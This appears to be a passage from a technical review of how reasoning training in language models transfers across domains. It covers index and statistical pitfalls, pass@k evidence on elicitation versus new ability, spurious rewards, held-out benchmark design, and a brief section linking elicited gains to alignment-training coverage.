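| Printed in the 2025 paper | 68.6% | 741.5% | 79.6% |
| Recalculated | 86% | 741.5% | 84% |
| Recalculated without ACPBench | −0.5% | −25% | 15% |

Two of the printed values don't match the scores. One of them, 68.6, is also the same model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. The reinforcement-learning model's printed average on these four benchmarks, 60.0, should be 51.0. The recalculated values for the non-reasoning tasks match the printed ones.

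These discrepancies matter less than the index of 741.5%, which is correct under the formula. The model improved on only two of the four targets, but its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%, which outweighed the other results in the average. Without ACPBench, its index is negative. The reinforcement-learning model's index stays positive but falls from 84% to 15%, which suggests much weaker transfer.

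The denominator is the other half of the problem, because dividing by a small gain in mathematics makes any change in the targets look large. SFT without thinking raised mathematics scores by an average of only 18% in relative terms, compared with 157% for SFT with thinking. SFT with thinking lowered scores on non-reasoning benchmarks by more, an average of 24.5 points compared with 16.6, yet its index is −41%, while the index for SFT without thinking is −250%. A model can therefore improve its index by gaining more in mathematics, even if its scores on other tasks fall further.

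The denominator is small, and most of it comes from a few exam problems. SFT without thinking raised the two AIME scores by 3.0 and 3.7 points, or about one problem per exam. If the model had solved one more problem on each exam, its index would have been 400%. If its AIME scores had not changed, the index would have been about 5,800%.

The formula is undefined when a starting score is zero. Two base models in the audit, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.0 on AIME, yet the paper lists indices of 88.5% and 93.7% for their trained versions. By contrast, a benchmark that starts at 90% can contribute a relative gain of at most 11%, even if training leaves no errors, so a model's strongest domains hardly count.

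### Format effects and hidden losses

ACPBench's starting score is itself suspect. The study used multiple-choice questions with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The base model scored only 10.7, which suggests that many of its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model using its own chat format and measured 54.3. After mathematics training, their models scored 61.8 with SFT and 66.1 with reinforcement learning, close to the scores that Huan and colleagues found. The two studies' results therefore differ mainly in the starting score.

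On the four other-reasoning benchmarks, the scores that Cheng, Huang and colleagues report give an index of about 20% for reinforcement learning and 2% for SFT. The comparison with the first study isn't exact, because they used a different fourth mathematics test and trained for longer. But 20% is much closer to the first study's index without ACPBench (15%) than with it (84%).

Format can also exaggerate forgetting. HaluEval asks whether content is factual or invented, so random guessing would score about 50%. The SFT models scored 2.3 and 3.3, which is too low to be explained only by a reduced ability to tell fact from invention. An example from Huan and colleagues suggests what happened. They asked an SFT model to repeat a request and then write a resignation email, and it produced thousands of words of debate about the instructions but no email. This is a failure, but it doesn't show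 that the model had forgotten how to write emails.

Averages can hide losses of either kind. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 11.8 to 53.6 on CoQA and from 50.0 to 63.5 on MC-TACO, but fell by 6.6 points on IFEval and 6.7 on HaluEval. The index for these four benchmarks is about 125%, almost entirely because of CoQA. The model also became less likely to refuse harmful requests, scoring 8.4 and 7.7 points lower on two safety tests that the index doesn't include.

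One remedy is the forgetting score in *TMS* (2026), which sets every gain to zero before averaging, so improvement in one domain can't cancel a loss in another. For the four benchmarks above, this score is −3.3 points. It can still miss losses within a benchmark. If a model learns to answer ten questions correctly but starts getting ten others wrong, its total doesn't change. Researchers can detect this only by comparing answers question by question.

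### How much SFT forgets

Apart from format, how much a model forgets after SFT depends heavily on the training procedure. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. When they then trained for eight passes, scores in several other domains fell at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1 to 63.3, IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9 and HaluEval from 54.7 to 72.8.

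Extra training steps alone don't explain the difference. With 640 steps in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a GPQA-Diamond score of 59.9, while a single pass through all 20,000 gave 46.8. Solution quality also mattered. Eight passes through NuminaMath, which has poorer solutions, cut the LiveCodeBench score to 20.4. Safety didn't recover in the same way. The models trained on long solutions improved at reasoning but became easier to get harmful answers from.

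Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, studied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools and tracked its average score on a set of older abilities. Compared with the settings that gave the best tool-use score, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced that score by 1.03 points but kept the average on older abilities 9.27 points higher. In another experiment, a Llama model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matched the gains of reinforcement learning on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with essentially no forgetting.

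These results conflict with the view that SFT forgets because it is not on-policy. They also weaken the comparison in Huan and colleagues' controlled study, which used the same mathematics problems for both methods but a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT. Other SFT settings might have caused much less forgetting. The difference in learning rates is not itself a flaw, because a given rate doesn't have the same effect in both methods.

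However, gentle training doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate made transfer even weaker in a single pass through the long solutions. Joshi and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could keep its old abilities while learning tasks with short answers, and preserving a score may require different settings from raising it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) audited existing models and ran single-domain training experiments, and found that gains transferred inconsistently and could vanish where the target required a different pattern of reasoning. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' study, training on the same mathematics problems with the same reinforcement-learning method lowered a Qwen model's tool-use score from 30.9 to 22.7 but raised a Gemma model's from 43.3 to 52.6.

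### Choosing a scale

Several alternatives to the index avoid dividing by the starting score. Applied to Huan and colleagues' four other-reasoning benchmarks, they give:

| Average change | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | +15.2 | +14.0 | +20.8 |
| Points, without ACPBench | +0.9 | −0.9 | +9.5 |
| Log-odds | +0.73 | +0.69 | +0.99 |
| Log-odds, without ACPBench | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.40 |
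| Targets that improved | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Reinforcement learning leads in every row, so this part of the original conclusion doesn't depend on the index. The apparent transfer from SFT depends on ACPBench whichever scale we use, and changing the scale can't correct a starting score that measured the wrong thing.

Raw points are easiest to understand and don't exaggerate gains from a low start. But the same improvement in ability can produce different point gains at different starting scores, as the S-shaped curve in the Rosetta Stone formula implies. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, turn that curve into a straight line.

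Cheng, Huang and colleagues provide a theoretical reason to use log-odds. In their simplified model of reinforcement learning, a language model first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. If it trains on a single problem, the probability *π* of picking one of the strategies that work on that problem changes according to

$$\Delta \operatorname{logit} \pi_{\text{target}} = c \, \Delta \operatorname{logit} \pi_{\text{source}}$$

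where logit means log-odds and *c* measures how similarly the model represents the two problems. If *c* is 0.5 and training multiplies the odds on the source problem by nine, the odds on the target problem triple, wherever they started. A ratio of log-odds gains would then measure something stable, which a ratio of point gains would not. The result concerns the choice of strategy on single problems, though, and a benchmark score averages over many problems with different starting odds. The strategies that work on the source problem may also fail on the target, in which case a positive *c* lowers the target score.

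Log-odds are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, and near those limits small errors in the score become large errors in the log-odds. With 200 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.5 at 2%. Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing, like the one Epoch AI makes, before they are converted to log-odds.

A further step is to convert the gain in log-odds to a gain on a fitted capability scale, which the Rosetta Stone formula does by dividing it by the benchmark's slope. With the slopes from Epoch AI's example, a log-odds gain of 0.8 corresponds to 10 index points on WeirdML but 3.8 on ARC-AGI. This makes gains on different benchmarks comparable, provided that slopes estimated from differences between models also hold for changes within one model.

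The share of target domains that improve can be calculated without putting the gains on a common scale, and a single extreme result can't dominate it. However, it treats a gain of 0.1 points the same as one of 50. With few targets, it can also easily be high by luck. If training had no effect and each of four scores were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all four would rise in about one of every 16 experiments. The share is therefore most useful alongside the individual gains and their margins of error.

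### Statistical error

Suppose a model answers half of 200 test questions correctly. Its score would be somewhat different on another 200 questions of the same kind, so it has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5 points, and a 95% interval of about ±10 points. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a gain of 6.1 points, like that of SFT without thinking, would be well within that margin.

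Transfer experiments can do better because both versions of the model answer the same questions. Most questions will be easy for both or too hard for both, and these add nothing to the difference. If training turns a share *g* of the *n* questions from wrong to right and a share *l* from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g - l)^2}{n}}$$

A model that improves from 100 to 112 correct answers out of 200 gains 6 percentage points. If it got 20 questions right that it had previously missed, and missed 8 that it had previously got right, the standard error of the gain is 2.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Treating the two scores as independent, instead of pairing them by question, would widen the interval to about −4 to 16, and the experimenter couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024)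 recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors whenever a study compares models.

Sampling several answers to each question reduces a different source of error. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In the extreme case where both models have a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, sampling ten answers per question shrinks the interval from ±10 to about ±3 points. Extra samples don't help if a model always gives the same answer.

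Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so ten answers to each of 30 questions provide less information than 300 independent results. Researchers should average the answers to each question before calculating the error across questions. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. Ignoring it seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

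All of these methods measure the error for one particular trained copy. A claim about what mathematics training does to a model needs several training runs with different seeds. Suppose the gains from separate runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average is about ±5 points, because three results give a poor estimate of the spread. With ten runs it is about ±1.4. If every run uses the same test, this interval leaves out the error from the choice of questions, which more training runs can't reduce.

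A transfer matrix needs a stricter significance threshold than a single comparison. In a five-by-five matrix, 20 cells measure transfer between different domains. If each has a 95% interval, one cell on average will appear to show a gain or loss even if training changed nothing outside its own domain. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that a ranking needs both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of cells. For 20 cells, it widens an interval of ±10 points to about ±15, which is larger than most of the cross-domain gains and losses in Xi and colleagues' matrix.

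## New ability or readier use of an old one

A rise in a target-domain score can pass every statistical check and still reflect readier use of an old ability (elicitation) rather than a new ability (acquisition). To tell which, researchers test the model as it was before the training, giving it many tries at each question.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

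$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. Since researchers don't know *p*, they sample *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible sets of *k* answers would include at least one of them:

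$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k curves of two models can cross as *k* increases. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 60% of the time and never solves the other three. On one try, the trained model scores 42% and the base model 5%. With 64 tries, the trained model scores 70% and the base model 96%. The curves cross at about *k* = 24.

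Crossing curves mean that training made some correct answers more frequent and others rarer, and that the base model solves more problems when given enough tries. The trained model may still solve some problems that the base model can't, because each curve is an average over problems. If training enabled a model to solve one new problem but left it unable to solve three others, the curves would cross in the same way.

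### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models more likely to find answers they could already find, but adds no new reasoning ability. They compared published RLVR models with their starting models. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

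The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries (*k* = 128). Tests in programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

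They also checked whether the trained models' solutions were new. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned the trained model's written solutions about as much probability as its own more typical ones, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@*k* than its base model at every *k*, so comparing pass@*k* can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

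*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. It examined 29 grade-school word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

### Replies from other tasks and larger models

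Cheng and colleagues drew pass@k curves for two models trained on all six domains of GURU. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's curve crossed its base model's at *k* = 64, as Yue and colleagues' account predicts. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model throughout the range tested. On Zebra puzzles, which involve working out from a list of clues which attributes go together, both trained models surpassed the highest scores their base models reached. The smaller one levelled off at around 32 tries, and the larger one was still improving at the end of the range.

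The Zebra result is good evidence of a new ability, but not of transfer between domains, because the GURU training data included Zebra puzzles. GURU-7B scored 39.4% on the puzzles. Three other 7-billion-parameter models started from the same base but trained on mathematics or a broader set of mostly scientific questions, and they scored 1% or less. Some of that difference may come from the structured answer format the puzzles require.

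Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics, web questions or chat raised pass@k at every *k* up to 32 on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6%, depending on the training. Only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format before training, so better formatting explains little of the gain on this benchmark. These results are still compatible with elicitation, because the pass@k curves from before and after training may cross above *k* = 32, and a model can make fewer reasoning errors by applying its existing methods more consistently.

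A more direct objection is that averages can hide newly solvable problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in ordinary RLVR training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the average fell. Chance can produce some of these apparent discoveries. A base model that solves a problem once in 300 tries on average will miss it in all 256 samples about 43% of the time, and might solve it in the next 256 without any training.

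Their second experiment is less open to this objection. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. Chen and colleagues therefore trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and penalized those answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The fall that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be partly due to the choice of training problems.

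Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located much of the gain in a small number of word choices. They took a 4-billion-parameter base model and its RLVR-trained version and let the base model write the answers. Wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on one try. A separate run with more samples gave these pass@k scores on 120 AIME problems:

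| Tries per problem | Base | RLVR-trained | Base with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base and trained models tie at 256 tries, but the combination is 6 points ahead of the trained model. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than you would conclude from its pass@256. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that training created new solutions.

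### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out existing skills, it may not need accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

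The Qwen model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning seems to matter. Before training, it did this in about 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. The share of answers with code rose above 90% under every kind of misleading reward. But if training had made every answer include code without making either kind more accurate, the score would have risen by just 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

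Researchers disagree about how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues point to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. They argue that this rule favours behaviour that was already likely. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations. One is that this bias is too small to matter and stronger models benefit for other reasons. The other is that the model had memorized the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was newer than the models, and that the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

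Memorization can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2's initial training. Random rewards did little for the earlier checkpoints, but produced large gains in some runs once the model had started a later stage with more specialized data. Gains varied widely between runs. In one experiment, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

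The same study shows that models with the same score can differ greatly in latent ability. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A transfer experiment that started from the second checkpoint could record a huge gain even if the model learned very little that was new. As a simple safeguard, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the base model with a good prompt before its gain is credited to better reasoning.

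### Longer training and combinations of old skills

Two studies claim that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues concluded. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL found that prolonged training uncovered solutions the base model didn't produce even with extensive sampling, and Yuan and colleagues found the same for tasks that combine simpler skills.

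Elicitation and acquisition are hard to tell apart when a task combines many steps. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in five billion tries. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. The model could already do each step before training, but it could not have produced the complete solution in any realistic number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle the multiplicative barrier and argues that models overcome it by practising problems they can already solve.

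Mastering the steps may not be enough, however. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution for it to reward. Once models had seen a modest number of examples of combining operations, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or amplifies existing ones depends on the state of the base model.

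Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested how often published models gain new abilities. The study compared 20 RLVR models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their starting models on mathematics and physics. All 20 had trained on competition mathematics. Where developers disclosed the training mix, physics nearly always made up about 1% or less of the data, so the physics gains are mostly transfer.

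Yang divided each gain into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain on problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the loss on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. At the token limits used in training, physics scores rose by an average of about 4.6 points. Finishing contributed 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3.

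The main physics set included only problems that another model could sometimes solve, which limits how large reach could be. But reach never exceeded 1.8 points on a harder set without this filter, or 2.1 points on any set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% still counted as new abilities after more sampling and a reading of the solutions. One of the 20 models was ProRL's second version, and its physics gain at its own token limit came entirely from finishing.

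As of late 2026, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary RLVR mostly helps models of this size more readily use abilities they already have. It does not support their stronger suggestion that the base model sets a fixed upper limit, since some models gained new abilities when training used unfamiliar puzzles, concentrated on unsolved problems, or combined skills. The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, which receive much more reinforcement learning.

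### Guesses, rare successes and sampling settings

A model can score well at large values of *k* by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a guessed program will almost never pass a full set of tests.

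If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 samples, its pass@256 is only 2.5%, and most studies would count the problem as unsolved. A laboratory that sampled 30,000 answers would still have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer, but it would need a checker to pick that answer out from thousands of wrong ones. Without a checker, a plan with three such steps would succeed once in a trillion attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 60% therefore changes what the model can do in practice, whether we call the original ability latent or absent.

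Sampling settings can also move the point where curves cross. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next tokens, so a higher temperature gives more varied answers. RLVR tends to make answers less varied, which lowers performance at large *k*. Cheng and colleagues recovered some of this loss by raising the temperature or allowing less likely tokens. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still performed worse than the base model at large *k*. A fair comparison would give each model its own best temperature at every *k*.

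A short token limit can also lead researchers to mistake brevity for a new ability. Yang selected physics and mathematics problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

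### Elicited gains as sharp left turn analogues

A gain that comes from eliciting existing skills can still be part of a sharp left turn analogue, because Claim 1, that capabilities generalize far, can hold wherever the skills came from. One of the DeepMind researchers' mechanisms for a rapid transition is a capability overhang, in which latent skills become usable all at once. For example, a system might start to understand its own situation and use that knowledge in planning, which would make its other skills more effective.

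Zhang and colleagues produced a tiny effect of this kind when they made the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR, with no change to its weights. An overhang would require much larger gains of this kind across many domains.

For an analogue, the important question is whether alignment training could act on the ability while it was latent. Suppose honesty training samples eight answers to each prompt. If the model uses a skill successfully in 20% of its answers, 83% of prompts will produce at least one success, so training can shape how the model behaves when using the skill. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 answers, fewer than one prompt in a thousand will produce a success. A later rise to 60% would be elicitation in both cases, but only the second rise would test the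 model's honesty in largely new circumstances.

This calculation assumes that alignment training affects only the behaviour it samples. It might also change something inside the model that the latent skill depends on, and pass@k can't detect that change. But experimenters can at least measure pass@k in every target domain before the capability training, with *k* set to the number of answers that the alignment training sampled per prompt. If the model already solves most problems within *k* answers, a higher score after the capability training is a weak test of whether its alignment extends to new abilities.

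## What makes a test domain held out

A higher score in a target domain is evidence of transfer only if training left that domain out. Researchers who run their own training experiments can check this because they chose the data. They usually can't check it for a frontier model, because developers keep their training data secret. A test can also be new to a model in one respect and familiar in another, so it matters which part is new.

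### Questions, task types, subjects and skills

Suppose a model trains on chess puzzles, in which it has to find the single best move in a position. A later test can hold out four different things:

| Held out | Example of a test | What could still explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | New chess positions | Better chess |
| Task type | Explaining why a chess player lost | Knowledge of chess |
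| Subject | Finding the best move in draughts | A habit of looking several moves ahead |
| Underlying skills | Judging the tone of a letter | Something useful in almost any task, such as following the answer format |

Many suites hold out only the questions. *Honkaku Bench*, for example, contains 70 murder mysteries from a privately held college-level competition, none of which appears online. But locked rooms and false alibis are staples of detective fiction, so training data that includes a lot of it will cover the genre well.

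A suite can also hold out the subject but keep the task type. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learn to predict how a computing environment will respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, training only on a command-line terminal raised the terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose in three environments not used in that training: from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 in calls to software tools. The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge about how environments behave, since terminal commands and tool calls look different. But the prediction task was the same in every environment, and the model had never trained on it before. The gains in the other environments appeared within the first 10 training steps, so the model may mostly have been learning what a good prediction looks like.

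No test suite can hold out every skill, because almost all tests require reading and following instructions. A suite that did would also be useless for measuring transfer. If Thorndike was right that practice carries over only through shared elements, training on the source should never improve performance on a target that shares no skills with it. Researchers need to know which skills the source and target share so they can tell a gain in planning from a gain in formatting.

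### What can stand in for confirmation

An outsider would have to search a frontier model's training data to confirm that the model hasn't seen a benchmark's questions. Even an outsider with access would find exact copies more easily than translations or rewordings. Task types and subjects are harder to check, because a collection of practice tasks labelled "games" might or might not include anything close to a particular game. And nobody can search a data set for a skill such as planning ahead. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect evidence.

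One option is to keep the tasks secret. This works best when the evaluator runs the model on its own computers. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, keeps a "semi-private" set for testing such models and a separate, fully private set. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports record scores only on these two sets.

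Evaluators can also generate new questions with a program, although the task type may not be new. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions from simulated games, chosen so that a chess engine finds exactly one best move. None of the positions appears in any other source. But Epoch AI has published the generator, so a developer could use it to make thousands of practice puzzles.

Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't have been in that data, but later models may have trained on them. EnigmaEval is a set of puzzles from puzzle hunts. Epoch AI notes that Scale AI tested most models on it after the puzzles came out, and marks those scores with a warning about contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. A recent question may also closely resemble an old one.

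The best evidence comes from open models with published training data, such as the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can search the data for a benchmark's questions and measure how much of it concerns a given subject. But these models are much weaker than frontier models, so the results may not apply to the systems that matter most for safety.

### Puzzles from an undisclosed game

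Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes a test suite that combines secrecy with generated questions. It contains 100 positions from an undisclosed game, a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known one. A program played random games up to the middle and kept positions with a single best next move. The model receives each position as text and submits one move. Illegal moves count as wrong. To make it harder for developers to prepare, Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt or any example positions or transcripts. Models have been improving on the suite.

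The chess suite is public and has almost the same format as the secret game. Its best score was below 40% when it came out in December 2025, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists 64% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If only the chess scores had risen, preparation for chess would be the obvious explanation. Scores rose in the secret game too, which makes that explanation less likely.

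Models may still have had undisclosed training on the game. It is well known, so pre-training has probably included its rules and some discussion of strategy, and a developer that trains models on many games might have included this one without knowing about the benchmark. Any model that has practised chess puzzles has also seen this type of task. The suite is therefore good evidence against deliberate preparation, but weaker evidence that models can handle an unfamiliar subject.

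Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When the auditing organization Generality Labs reviewed the chess puzzles, it found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets without submitting an answer. Epoch AI changed the test so that the model must answer immediately when its budget runs out. Readers can't look for similar problems in the secret suite because they have no transcripts.

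### Rebuilding programs in rare languages

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original, read its documentation and see some example tests, but has no internet access. According to Epoch AI, the rebuilt program must reproduce the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the model never sees. If the model saw every test, it could pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

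The suite has 25 target programs, including data tools, interpreters and cryptographic software. The public leaderboard uses the 15 larger ones and usually requires each in both Go, a widely used language, and Ada, a much rarer one. Each model attempts each of the resulting 30 tasks three times. Using the same programs in both languages separates the effect of the language from the difficulty of the program. Models do nearly as well in the rare languages, so their programming ability doesn't depend closely on how much practice they had in each language.

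The programs that models rebuild in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* are less clearly held out. Most are open-source, and models have probably seen the original code in pre-training. *MirrorCode* reports that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they did seem to have memorized, so memorization doesn't seem to be the main factor in the results. Epoch AI can't rule out that memorization helps, but expects the ability to carry over to programs that models have never seen. It also keeps three of the 25 programs private.

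Ada is rare in public code, but there is still a fair amount of it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five rarer languages that were designed to be bizarre, including Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight symbols. These languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer public repositories than Python, and no model developer has a commercial reason to train on them.

In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) showed that strong models get around this obstacle by writing a program in a familiar language that generates the code in the unfamiliar one. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that banning such generators reduced the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, from 80 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus solved 63 when it could write generators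 in JavaScript.

The language was held out in these experiments, but the models solved most of the problems with ordinary programming skill. That still counts as competence in a new domain, since they produced working Brainfuck. The scores under the ban show how much they could do in Brainfuck itself. According to the study's website, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, Python helper code derived from Opus's work also sharply improved two weaker models, though it contained no solutions. The weaker models had apparently lacked a strategy more than knowledge of the language. Models might use the same strategy for Ada in MirrorCode, in which case similar scores in Go and Ada would reflect an ability to work around a rare language as well as knowledge of it.

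### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. The record was still only 1.5% when ARC Prize published *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7% in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November.

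Those scores come from the standard setup, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also reports results from an adapted setup, which uses the developer's own memory tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup.

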